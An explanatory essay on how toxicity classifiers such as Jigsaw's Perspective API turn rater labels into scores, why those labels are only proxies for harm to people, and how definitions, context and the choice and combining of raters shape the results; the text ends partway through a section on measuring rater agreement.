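# Toxicity classifiers: how labels, loss functions and scores come apart from harm to people

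## What a toxicity score is and what it stands in for

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a *toxicity score*, a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how abusive the text is. News sites and game companies use the score to decide which comments a moderator should read first, which to hold back, and when to warn the person typing. Social scientists use it to measure how hostile a debate has become. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to clean the text their models learn from and to grade what the models write.

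The main reason to automate moderation is the volume of comments. In 2017 the New York Times's moderators read about 11,000 comments a day before publication, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, so the paper opened only about 10 per cent of its articles to comments. The work can also damage moderators' mental health, as Rieder and Skop note in *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021). A program can score every comment as it arrives. But people worry about abusive text because it can frighten others, stop them from writing, make them ill or lead to physical harm. These effects are the *target harm*, and a classifier has no record of them because it is trained on readers' opinions of the text.

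### From a pile of comments to a decision

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) documents nearly the whole process in one real case. Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, and Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They wanted to find personal attacks among 63 million comments that Wikipedia's editors had left on discussion pages between 2004 and 2015.

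The team first took a random sample of 37,611 comments, of which only about 0.9 per cent were attacks. (The share of texts in a stream that are in fact toxic, under whatever definition is in force, is the *base rate*.) A program cannot learn much from so few examples, so the team added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, posted around the time of each block. About 17 per cent of those were attacks.

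The comments then went to *raters*, people paid or asked to judge texts. For each comment, at least ten workers from a crowd-work site judged whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. The recorded judgement of a text is its *label*, a word used both for one rater's answer and for the combined answer of several.

The program starts with arbitrary settings and scores the labelled comments. A *loss function* turns the distance between scores and labels into a single number, and training repeatedly adjusts the settings to reduce that number until it stops falling. Wulczyn and colleagues gave their program only short runs of letters or words from each comment, with no information about who wrote it or what it replied to. Once trained, the program could score all 63 million comments, the vast majority of which no rater had seen.

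A score of 0.4 does not yet settle anything. Someone has to pick a *threshold*, the score at or above which a text counts as toxic. Wulczyn and colleagues picked 0.425, because at that point the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. Scaled to 100,000 randomly chosen comments, their error rates come to roughly these counts:

| | Most raters call it an attack | Most raters do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
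| Classifier flags it | 567 | 333 (false positives) | 900 |
| Classifier lets it through | 333 (false negatives) | 98,767 | 99,100 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

A *false positive* is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful text that it misses. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 567 out of 900, or 0.63. *Recall* is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. It is also 567 out of 900 here, but only because the team chose a threshold that makes the number of flagged texts equal the number of harmful ones. A higher threshold would usually raise precision and lower recall. The percentage of correct answers is of little use when attacks are so rare, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99,100 of these comments correctly, compared with 99,334 for this classifier.

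Whether 0.63 is good enough depends on what the flags are used for. Wulczyn and colleagues wanted to count attacks, and for that it hardly matters that more than a third of the flags are wrong, because the missed attacks offset them. They could estimate that fewer than a fifth of the attacks in 2015 led to a warning or a block within a week. If a site deleted every flagged comment, the same error rate would matter more, because 333 people would lose harmless comments.

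### Five substitutions

In the table's columns, "harmful" means that most of ten hired annotators ticked a box. The builders of a classifier substitute one thing for another five times to get from an injury to a ticked box and then to a deletion. An invented comment shows what these substitutions can lose.

A woman named Samira comments on a newspaper article about school budgets, arguing that the school should keep its music teacher. Somebody replies, "Still talking, Samira? I'd have thought people on Mill Lane knew when to keep quiet." Samira lives on Mill Lane but has never mentioned it on the site. She stops commenting and takes a different route home for several weeks.

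The newspaper cannot observe what happens to Samira, so it instead needs a description of the kind of comment that causes such harm. The explicit definition of what a tool should measure is called its *construct*. Jigsaw's construct, the best known, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. The reply to Samira arguably fits this definition. But the definition does not include her fear on the way home, and would not include it even if she had kept commenting.

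**Raters' judgements replace the definition.** Ten people read the reply without seeing the article or knowing where Samira lives. Three call it toxic, while the other seven see a snide remark about a street.

**The judgements are combined into one label.** By majority vote the reply is labelled not toxic, and the label doesn't record that three annotators disagreed. A team might instead keep the proportion who called it toxic, 0.3, which shows that annotators disagreed but not why.

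In live use, the trained model gives this sentence a score instead of raters giving it a label. The model was trained on thousands of other sentences but not this one, and it returns 0.2 because the sentence contains no insult or obscenity.

**The score gives way to a yes or a no.** With a threshold of 0.425, the reply stays up.

In this story, the model closely predicted the raters' labels, and the raters fairly judged the words in front of them. The *gap between score and label* is the error a classifier makes in predicting what raters would say, and it is small for the Mill Lane reply. The *gap between label and harm* is the difference that would remain even if the classifier predicted raters perfectly, and it accounts for nearly all of the difference between the score and the harm to Samira. Labels can also overstate harm, as when two old friends trade insults that every rater calls toxic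 but neither friend is hurt.

More labelled comments and a better model can make scores match labels more closely without making the labels a better measure of harm. Each label is a *proxy label*, meaning that it stands in for harm that nobody observed, and the model has no other information about that harm. Measuring how well the labels reflect harm requires evidence about how people were affected.

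The Wikipedia study tested how well its classifier predicted raters' judgments, not how well it predicted harm. Wulczyn and colleagues had the classifier and small groups of raters each predict the pooled judgment of ten other raters, and the classifier did better than three raters pooled together. They accurately called it a surrogate for crowd workers. They also warned that they knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's own editors, and they left the effect of personal attacks on a person's later contributions to future research. To choose the question for raters, they tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This makes the labels more consistent, but it is no evidence that the chosen wording tracks harm more closely than the ones they dropped.

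Labels still have some value. Most people can recognise a death threat, and comments that ten out of ten strangers call an attack probably do more damage than comments that none of them call one. But this link between label and harm is a reasonable guess, and no step in building a classifier checks it.

### Who can be harmed

The most obvious harm is to the person attacked. In a Wikimedia Foundation survey that Wulczyn and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of those who had experienced harassment said they took part less in the project where it happened. This is the harm that Jigsaw's definition describes most directly.

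Bystanders can also withdraw from a discussion, even if no one has addressed them. Adams (2018), in the Google blog post *New York Times*, reported that 27 per cent of Americans said in 2017 that they would not post a comment after seeing harassment online. Google's launch announcement for its classifier said that almost a third of American internet users censor what they post for fear of retribution. Both figures rely on people's own accounts, which may overstate how often they hold back. If the figures are even roughly right, silent bystanders could easily outnumber direct targets, and a site's records would not show them.

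A third group may never see the text. Hostile talk about a minority can circulate among people who enjoy it, drive nobody out of the conversation, and still contribute to an assault on someone in the street. Rieder and Skop mention the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the Christchurch shootings, both of which led to demands for stricter moderation, particularly of Facebook. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point to reports on more recent riots in Britain and Spain. Online speech is widely accepted to have played a part in such events, but how much violence a given amount of it causes is much harder to establish, and a toxicity score doesn't measure it.

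Toxicity classifiers can also harm people whose writing they wrongly flag, who may lose the comment, their account or the wish to try again. These errors affect some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, as Hartmann and colleagues recount, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. Later researchers found that the same tool too often flagged African-American English and slurs that their targets have reclaimed, and that it misclassified replies condemning hatred as hateful. The people wrongly flagged are therefore often members of the groups that abuse targets, and an inaccurate classifier can harm them both by missing attacks on them and by getting their own writing deleted.

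### The rise and closure of Perspective

Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, has shaped both the practice and the study of toxicity scoring more than any other tool. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A website sends Perspective a text and gets back a toxicity score, along with scores for insults, threats, profanity and the like.

According to Rieder and Skop, the project grew out of a meeting between a group at Jigsaw and women whom Gamergate, a campaign of organised harassment in the video-game world, had tried to drive off the internet. The project therefore began with harm to identifiable people. The Wikipedia work, called Detox, came next and supplied the method of using hired raters and a trained model. Vice described Detox as a joint project of Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. Fortune (2017) reported that the New York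 Times and Wikipedia had used the tool for months before its public launch on 23 February 2017.

At the launch, Google explained that Perspective scores a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Nieman Lab (2017) printed some of the demonstration examples, all about climate change. "They are liberal idiots who are uneducated" scored high, "Fools" scored in the middle, and "It's a natural phenomenon" scored low. The outlet noted that Perspective was not presented as a measure of accuracy. A reporter who tried Perspective for MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) found the results erratic within a day.

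Jigsaw also trained a separate set of models using moderators' decisions at the New York Times as labels. The Times shared these decisions along with 16 million comments going back to 2007, and Jigsaw used them to build a score for how likely the paper would be to reject a comment. Rieder and Skop learned in interviews that other news outlets use this score to promote high-quality discussion, which means they apply the Times's moderation standards to their own comments.

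By February 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021), and organisations were using the same kind of score in very different ways. The New York Times used it to sort its moderators' queue and approve the comments most likely to pass. Coral, a commenting system owned by Vox Media, warned people before they posted. In a controlled study with the newspaper company McClatchy, 40 per cent of users changed their comment after such feedback. The gaming platform FACEIT issued warnings and bans, with an appeal to a human moderator, and saw 20 per cent fewer toxic messages. The Portuguese publisher Cofina cut its human moderation by 60 per cent. These are a company's figures about its own product, and they measure edits, messages and hours of work rather than how the players and commenters fared. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation because such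 models will always make some mistakes.

Researchers have also adopted Perspective widely. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or examined it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline, testing its performance or comparing it with that of other systems. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion in social science, and 29 to filter the text on which language models train. The remaining 18 were critiques. The total is probably too low, since they could not obtain 57 papers and found 12 of the 241 only by following citations.

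In 140 of these papers, the score was the measuring instrument, so whatever it missed affected the findings. The 83 baseline papers tested Perspective against other sets of labels, many of them produced with Jigsaw's own instructions to raters. Agreement with those labels is evidence of how well the score predicts labels, but it doesn't show how well the labels reflect harm to people.

Hartmann and colleagues doubt that Perspective became so widely used because it was the most valid tool available. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, eventually covered 18 languages, and was associated with Google, Wikimedia and the New York Times. Once standard tests for language models included it, researchers who used anything else could not compare their results with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues grant that it outperformed academic models at finding hate speech in realistic conditions,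 though both did poorly. Jigsaw's head of engineering told Tech Brew in *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to check their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a stand-alone tool, and it offers users no direct help with switching to another tool. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a user suggested switching to general-purpose language models, and another participant reported that customers already use them to sort posts. Perspective is harder to replace for researchers, because nobody will be able to re-run an old measurement. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published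 Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026.

The labels will still influence toxicity scores after the service ends. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the comments that Jigsaw released for its public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

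## Stating the harm, whom it falls on and how much context is needed

The wording of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity still matters because the definition will outlast Perspective. A definition determines whose injury counts and whether a text is toxic because of its tone or its effect. If a team leaves these points open, each rater will decide them privately, and nobody will be able to reconstruct how.

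### From a broad concept to an instrument

Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie studied interviews with volunteers who moderate Facebook groups and found that the moderators had no consistent meaning for "toxic", as Iyer (2024) recounts in *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation*. They applied the word to an exchange, a person or a whole group. One moderator, from Mexico, connected it strongly with masculinity, and another knew it only from talk about romantic relationships. Many could not explain how they chose which posts to remove. A moderator can run a decent group on instinct, but a team that wants ten strangers to label comments the same way has to tell them what to look for.

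Social scientists have long had this problem with words such as "democracy" and "ideology". In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a four-level scheme from political science. The *background concept* is everything that people associate with a word. The construct, which they call the *systematised concept*, is an explicit definition narrowed from the background concept. The *instrument* is the procedures and materials used to apply that definition, including the raters' guidelines, the classifier and the rule for combining answers. Applying the instrument to particular texts produces *measurements*, such as toxicity scores.

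Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept includes every group and every way of demeaning it, so they first narrow the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then adopt a published definition that covers dehumanising or offensive associations and threats to people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still apply this definition differently, so the researchers draw on linguistics and social psychology for patterns that a reader can point to in a sentence, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. The measure is the number of such patterns in a text. They ask who should count the patterns, and with what guidelines, only after choosing this measure.

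This order of work lets people who know nothing about machine learning find mistakes in the definition. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns contains no slurs. Disabled people might want to add being called "inspirational", which few engineers would think of as demeaning. They would be unlikely to spot either omission by inspecting a trained classifier. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) also argues that disputes over what a construct means are disputes about values, and that the people most affected have less say when engineers settle those disputes indirectly, in the mathematics.

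An instrument is *reliable* if it gives similar results for similar inputs, and *valid* if the results mean what their user takes them to mean. When the Wikipedia team kept the wording on which raters agreed most, it improved reliability but did not change validity. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with an example from American health care. Hospitals wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest need for care, but they used models that predicted each patient's future costs, because costs are on record. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. In one such model, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of the patients selected for help were Black, although Black Americans are on average in worse health. Predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this, because the hospitals were using cost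 as a proxy for need, much as a rater's label is used as a proxy for harm.

Validity comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach gather evidence for it under seven headings. For a newspaper's toxicity score, they would lead to questions like these:

| Kind of validity | Question about the score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring comments look right to a sensible reader? |
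| Content | Does the definition cover the harm and nothing else, and do the raters' questions match the definition? |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with a sound measure of the same thing? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things, such as swearing or the mention of a minority? |
| Predictive | Does it predict something outside the text, such as who stops commenting? |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what moderators already know, for instance about which threads draw complaints? |
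| Consequential | What happens to people once the newspaper acts on the score? |

The usual test of a toxicity classifier compares its scores with labels that the team held back from training. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from predictive validity because the labels come from the same raters and the same questions as the training data. Agreement between measures, known as convergent evidence, can also be misleading. Programs that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending tend to agree partly because they all count arrests as if they were crimes. Two toxicity classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments will probably agree in the same way, including where both are wrong.

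### Rude, or likely to make someone leave

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Read literally, the definition requires both conditions. It therefore excludes insults that old friends trade for fun, because nobody leaves, and a courteous message that frightens its recipient into silence.

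The instructions that Rieder and Skop quote for raters keep the public definition's three adjectives but continue with "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" or stop sharing their views. Hartmann and colleagues read this as turning an "and" into an "or", so that a rater may call a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone. One could also read "or otherwise" as assuming that rudeness drives people away and asking raters to add whatever else does so. On either reading, a rater who sees a rude comment does not have to consider whether anyone would leave. The friends' insults and the courteous threat both count as toxic under these instructions, though neither meets the public definition. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research project that built Perspective, used the looser wording on its website, where it described comments that people had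 called "toxic" or likely to make them leave.

In a later study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) print the whole form they gave to raters. It offers four answers. "Very toxic" comments are very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, or otherwise very likely to make a user leave. "Toxic" has the wording above. "Not toxic" comments are neutral, civil or even nice, and very unlikely to discourage conversation. "Not sure" is for comments that could be toxic depending on the context. Separate questions ask about swearing, insults, threats and attacks on a group's identity. On the insults question, raters who are in doubt are told to err on the side of "yes" or "not sure". This pushes labels towards over-flagging, perhaps for good reason, since a missed insult can be worse than a false alarm. A website that receives only the finished score cannot detect this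 effect.

The wording also leaves open who would leave. On a site with a million readers, almost any remark about abortion will make someone close the page. A rater who pictures an average reader may decide that a jibe at a transgender commenter would drive nobody away, while a rater who pictures that commenter may decide the opposite. The form does not ask them whom they had in mind. (Experiments on social media also cast doubt on the premise that toxic comments mostly make people leave.)

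Jigsaw's documentation, as Rieder and Skop quote it, describes the score as how likely a reader is to *perceive* the comment as having the attribute in question. The score therefore predicts a perception. The public definition concerns manners and effect together, while the raters judged manners or effect. A newspaper editor who takes a score of 0.8 to mean an 80 per cent chance that somebody will leave the discussion is relying on a link between manners and effect that Jigsaw's raters were free to ignore.

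Perspective's narrower scores, such as those for threats, insults and profanity, do not clear this up. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw defined each in a single sentence and never explained how they differ, how they relate to toxicity as a whole, or whether the set is complete.

### What changes when the word changes

Researchers often treat "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" as interchangeable, and train or test a classifier on whichever labels they can get. *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations*, a University of Michigan study by Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, tested whether raters do the same. It compared how far the three categories overlapped, how much various factors helped to predict a rater's answers, and what the comments in each category contained. Raters did not use the words interchangeably, and features of the definitions and the raters' individual characteristics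 explained much of the difference. The study therefore advises researchers to choose the concept that fits their question. Those who can only afford an off-the-shelf classifier should at least state where its concept differs from theirs.

The definitions in *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023), which tests ChatGPT on the same three words, suggest why answers differ. A hateful comment expresses hatred of a targeted group or aims to humiliate or insult its members. An offensive one is hurtful, derogatory or obscene. A toxic one meets Jigsaw's description, except that readers need only *want* to leave. "Hateful" requires a group and depends partly on the writer's intent, "offensive" can apply to a single obscene word with no target, and "toxic" depends on a prediction about readers. A comment swearing at a dropped phone is offensive but hardly hateful. A calm paragraph arguing that the followers of one religion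 should lose the vote is hateful to many readers, though it contains nothing obscene.

The word that raters are given can also change which texts they rate worst. *HarmPot* (2024) asked raters how likely social media posts were to contribute to offline harm, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared their answers with older labels for the same kind of posts. Most profane posts received a 0 or a 1, most hateful posts received a 3, and posts with the older label "offensive" were spread from 0 to 2. These ratings are guesses, without any record of actual harm. Still, a classifier that gives high scores to swearing will put posts near the top of a moderator's queue that people judging the risk of violence would put near the bottom.

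Political scientists make a related distinction between impoliteness and intolerance. In *Detecting Multidimensional Political Incivility on Social Media*, Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues (2023) labelled the two separately in 13,000 political tweets, because a politician can deny opponents their rights in polite language. A score based mainly on rudeness is likely to miss this kind of intolerance. Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coders' judgements of political incivility. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best F1 that Gervais and colleagues found at any threshold was 0.33.

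*F1* combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of positive cases that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are right, with recall, the share of uncivil tweets it finds. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier scores 0.33 if a third of its flags are right and it finds a third of the uncivil tweets, or if it finds all of them but only one flag in five is right. F1 also depends on the base rate, so results from different collections of text are not directly comparable. If a fifth of all tweets were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would score 0.33.

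Because Gervais and colleagues tried every threshold, a badly chosen cut-off cannot explain the result. The result is weaker evidence that Perspective measures toxicity badly, since nobody trained it to find political incivility. The more serious fault lies with research that overlooks the difference between the two. Hartmann and colleagues found that some studies used the toxicity score for toxic language, as intended, while others used the identity-attack score as a stand-in for hate speech and usually acknowledged that the two differ. But some set out to study hate speech, incivility or the safety of language models, and then reported toxicity scores without mentioning that toxicity is a different thing. Such a study could conclude that a parliament had become more civil when its members were still insulting each other, but in more polished language.

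### Harms that a general definition leaves out

A definition of harm written for everybody can miss almost all the harms to a particular group. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) shows this with AI-generated images. The researchers, all at Microsoft, wrote guidelines for two communities: people who are blind or have low vision, and people with dwarfism. Disability experts first tried a range of image generators and noted recurring failures. They turned these into definitions, then checked and refined them with two disability advocacy organisations.

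Each set of guidelines lists six harms. For blind people, these include distorted anatomy, mechanical-looking eyes, blindfolds and other inappropriate eye coverings, and canes or Braille devices used incorrectly. For people with dwarfism, they include leaving them out of the picture, drawing adults as children or fantasy characters, showing them only as entertainers, and putting beards on women and children. None of this looks like hatred, and some of it looks like a technical glitch. But if a blind woman asks for a picture of someone like her making breakfast and gets a woman in a blindfold, she learns something about how the machine's makers see her.

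The team took 400 prompts for each community, in which members had described how they would like to appear in everyday activities. It ran every prompt through three image generators, producing 1,200 pictures per community. The prompts were not meant to provoke offensive images. Leading detectors of harmful images, including LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma2, rated every picture safe, but the disability experts found at least one of the listed harms in 32.2 per cent of the pictures for the blind and low-vision community and in 37.5 per cent of those for people with dwarfism.

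Developers built the detectors to find content such as hate, violence, self-harm and sexual material. The pictures contained none of these, so the detectors classified them correctly, and missed the harm only because the labels did not cover it.

The two percentages measure how often pictures breached a carefully made guideline, not how anyone felt about them. The five experts who judged the pictures took part as researchers in human–computer interaction with long-standing ties to the communities, rather than as community members, because the team wanted to spare members from potentially offensive images. To check the experts' consistency, three of them judged the same 100 pictures. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for dwarfism but only 0.65 for blindness. One expert then judged each remaining picture alone, so the percentage for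 blindness is the less certain of the two. The team relies on earlier research for evidence that such images damage people's self-image, schooling and job prospects.

Giving the models the new guidelines in writing helped surprisingly little. Without examples, both detectors and general-purpose models scored below random guessing, which would get an F1 of 0.32 for one community and 0.37 for the other. With example pictures, or with a series of questions about each picture, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.50 for one community and 0.78 for the other. The 0.50 is about what flagging every picture would have scored. Smaller models that the team trained on fewer than 100 examples reached 0.48 and 0.59, and their performance was sensitive to adding or removing a harm in the guidelines. Detectors of general harms reach about 0.9. A good written definition of harm can therefore exist for some time before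 any model can apply it.

Xu and colleagues also warn against merging all such guidelines into one list, since what harms one community may be irrelevant to another. For example, a blindfold is a bad sign in a portrait of a blind man at work but normal at a children's party.

### Who is speaking, to whom, and after what

Text depends on context at least as much as pictures do, but Perspective scored each text by itself. Rieder and Skop write that a system could also consider the structure of the conversation, readers' votes and flags, and even the writer's whole history of comments. Jigsaw's raters had also judged comments without the surrounding conversation. Because the labels and the scores left out the same context, comparing them could not show how much was missing.

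The best-known omission is the speaker's identity. Members of a group often use slurs among themselves that would hurt them coming from an outsider. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes used Perspective to score tweets by well-known American drag queens and other public figures. Some of the drag queens scored as more toxic on average than prominent white nationalists. Mock insults have long been part of drag culture, where they can express affection and teach people to stand up to real hostility.

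To give a classifier the speaker's identity, a website would need a record of which users are gay or Black, and many of them would have good reason to refuse to disclose this. Strangers could also lie about their identity, and people sometimes use a shared slur to hurt a member of their own group. The relationship between the speaker and the person addressed may be a better guide than the identity of either. A site could check whether they follow each other or have exchanged friendly messages, without asking anyone about their sexuality. That would help with banter between friends but do little for a performer addressing the public.

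Earlier messages matter most for *counterspeech*, replies that argue against hatred. These replies may quote an insult to condemn it. Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found that such replies get labelled as hateful. If a site deletes them, it removes the defence of the person under attack, and it may leave the original attack in place if that was more subtly worded.

Several teams have tested the effect of showing raters the preceding comment, with very different results. Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) had raters judge Wikipedia comments with and without it. In one experiment, about 5 per cent of the comments switched between toxic and not toxic. They also found no evidence that classifiers improved when given the context. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) asked raters to sort Reddit comments into hate speech, counterspeech and neutral comments, and most judgements changed when raters saw the preceding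 comment. The different tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. Most Wikipedia comments are harmless whatever came before them, but it is often impossible to tell whether a reply is counterspeech without seeing what it counters. A team that wants to know how much context it needs should therefore test this on the hard cases, because an average over all comments will make context look unnecessary.

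For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed raters a Reddit post and a chain of replies, laid out much as on the site, with one comment highlighted. Raters also answered a separate question about whether that comment was a reasoned reply offering a different view from the previous comment, which let them record counterspeech. Native speakers labelled just under 3,000 comments in six languages. The chains had at least three comments and ideally five, since the team considered it impractical to have raters read dozens. When the team examined apparent disagreements between raters, it often found that both readings were defensible. More context can prevent plain misunderstandings, but it does not guarantee a single right answer.

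Even a site that wanted to send Perspective the whole thread would have struggled, because the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text. Hartmann and colleagues note that the published documentation omits this limit. A developer who pasted the previous comment in front of the new one could have received a score for the previous comment instead.

Some context isn't in any thread. A rater who read every earlier comment still wouldn't have known that Samira lives on Mill Lane. The newspaper can learn this only from her, for instance through a reporting form where she can tell the moderator what they ought to know.

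### Harm that builds over months

Classifiers usually score one message at a time, but a person's situation can worsen over hundreds of messages. The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* has made this an issue for chatbots. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that the system scored the last image he sent at 0 per cent for self-harm risk, and that the company never stepped in.

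OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer, filed in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk long before he started using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on either account at the time.

The classifier in this dispute looks for signs of self-harm, and the danger was to the person writing, so the case differs from abuse in a comment section. But if the parents' figures are right, the case shows a problem that can affect any system that scores messages one at a time. Such a system may score an image as harmless because it has no access to the conversation around it. And 377 separate flags do not produce a warning about one boy unless somebody has decided to count flags per person over a stated number of weeks and has made someone responsible for acting on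 the total. Those decisions belong in the definition of what the system is to measure, because scoring each message more accurately would not replace them.

A classifier that scores each message separately can miss harassment. If forty people each send a woman one mildly sarcastic remark on the same evening, every remark may score 0.2, and she may still delete her account. Counting messages by recipient rather than by sender would reveal the pattern.

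To keep such totals, the system must store what a person has written or received, perhaps for months, and link it to a name. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw, citing privacy, advised against making toxicity scores part of users' profiles. A site that wants to protect people from slow harm must partly go against this advice, and it should decide in advance how long it keeps the record and who may see it.

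### One harm, two questions for raters

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful checklist for turning such decisions into a specification. The checklist was written for a different technique, which compares texts using lists of numbers that represent their meaning, but it also applies to toxicity classifiers. A team should briefly define the construct, list what could be mistaken for it, and state what counts and what does not. It should also collect examples that are clearly high, clearly low and borderline. Independent experts should then review how the complete instrument handles those examples, before anyone calculates an error rate.

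Samira's newspaper might begin with this harm: *a commenter stops posting, or changes her movements offline, because replies on the site make her afraid that someone will find or hurt her.* This definition excludes ordinary annoyance. It also excludes bystanders who go quiet and hatred of people who are not present, which are real harms that need their own measures. An instrument is most likely to produce false positives on swearing, fierce disagreement and the mere mention of a minority. Raters would see the article, the thread and anything the same writer had sent to the same person in the past three months.

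The editors consider two questions for the raters:

- **Question A:** Is this comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable?
- **Question B:** Imagine that you are the person addressed and have read everything shown here. Does this comment give you reason to fear that the writer might find or hurt you?

Two days after Samira speaks at a school meeting, a stranger replies to her: "Enjoyed your talk on Tuesday, Samira. You looked cold on the walk home, though. Bring a coat next time." Most raters would answer no to question A because the comment is friendly. Many would answer yes to question B because the stranger reveals that he watched her walk home. Another reader writes, "What a bloody stupid argument. Did you even look at the budget?" For this comment, most raters would answer yes to question A and many would answer no to question B.

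Question B fits the harm better, but it is slower and more expensive because raters have to read a thread and imagine being in someone else's position. They may also agree less often, since people differ in how safe they feel on a dark street, so the choice of raters will matter. The coat comment is also ambiguous, because its writer could be the neighbour who walked home beside Samira. She would know this, but the raters would not. The form therefore needs the option "it depends on whether she knows the writer", and the newspaper needs a moderator who can ask her.

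The editors might still prefer question A if their aim is to keep the comment section pleasant to read, because it costs little and suits that aim. They would have to call the result a rudeness score and find another way to notice the man who watched Samira walk home.

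## Choosing raters and combining their judgements

Samira's newspaper now has a question about fear to ask its raters. It still has to decide whom to choose as raters, how many should judge each comment, and what to do when they disagree.

Adding raters makes a label more stable. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had ten people rate each of 200 comments and counted how many ratings it took for the average to come within 10 per cent of the average for all ten. Two ratings were enough for 37 per cent of the comments and five were enough for 78 per cent, so they used five in their main study. This test shows how quickly a sample settles on the opinion of the pool it comes from, but not whether that pool is the right one. African Americans were 13.4 per cent of the American population when Jigsaw's researchers ran the study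 behind *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. Five raters drawn at random from that population would include no African Americans almost half the time (0.866⁵ ≈ 0.49).

### Ten answers, one label

Suppose ten people rate a remark about a minority. Two of them belong to that minority, and both call the remark toxic. Only one of the other eight does. The share of raters who call it toxic is 0.3, so the majority label is "not toxic".

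A second comment is a joke between two members of the same minority, in their own slang. Three of the eight raters from outside the minority call it toxic, and neither of the two raters from the minority does. The share of toxic votes is again 0.3, and the majority label is again "not toxic".

| Way of combining | Remark about the minority | Joke within the minority | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
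| Majority vote | Not toxic | Not toxic | Which side was larger |
| Share who say toxic | 0.3 | 0.3 | How many objected |
| Toxic if anyone objects | Toxic | Toxic | That somebody objected |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.56 | 0.19 | A blend of the two groups' views |
| Separate share for each group | Outsiders 0.125, members 1.0 | Outsiders 0.375, members 0 | Which group objected |
| All ten answers, with rater details | Everything above | Everything above | Who objected |

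A classifier trained on majority labels, or on the share of raters who object, gets the same target for both comments, although the people concerned reject one and accept the other. Flagging every comment that any rater objects to also treats the two alike. Kumar and colleagues considered using the highest of each comment's five ratings, but a single outlier often inflated it, so they used the median.

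Giving each group equal weight separates the comments, but it also makes each member's answer count four times as much as an outsider's, and two members are a small sample to weight so heavily. If the minority were evenly split on whether a comment was toxic, two members picked at random would both call it toxic a quarter of the time.

If a team keeps every rater's answers, it can later change how it combines them without paying for new labels. But the team then holds a record of its raters' race, sexuality or politics. Jigsaw's researchers had an outside company recruit the raters and keep their details. The researchers received only pseudonymous answers.

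### Measuring agreement

Teams often judge labels by how far the raters agree. Raw agreement is a poor guide when most comments are harmless, because two people who nearly always answer "not toxic" will usually agree, whatever they read. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

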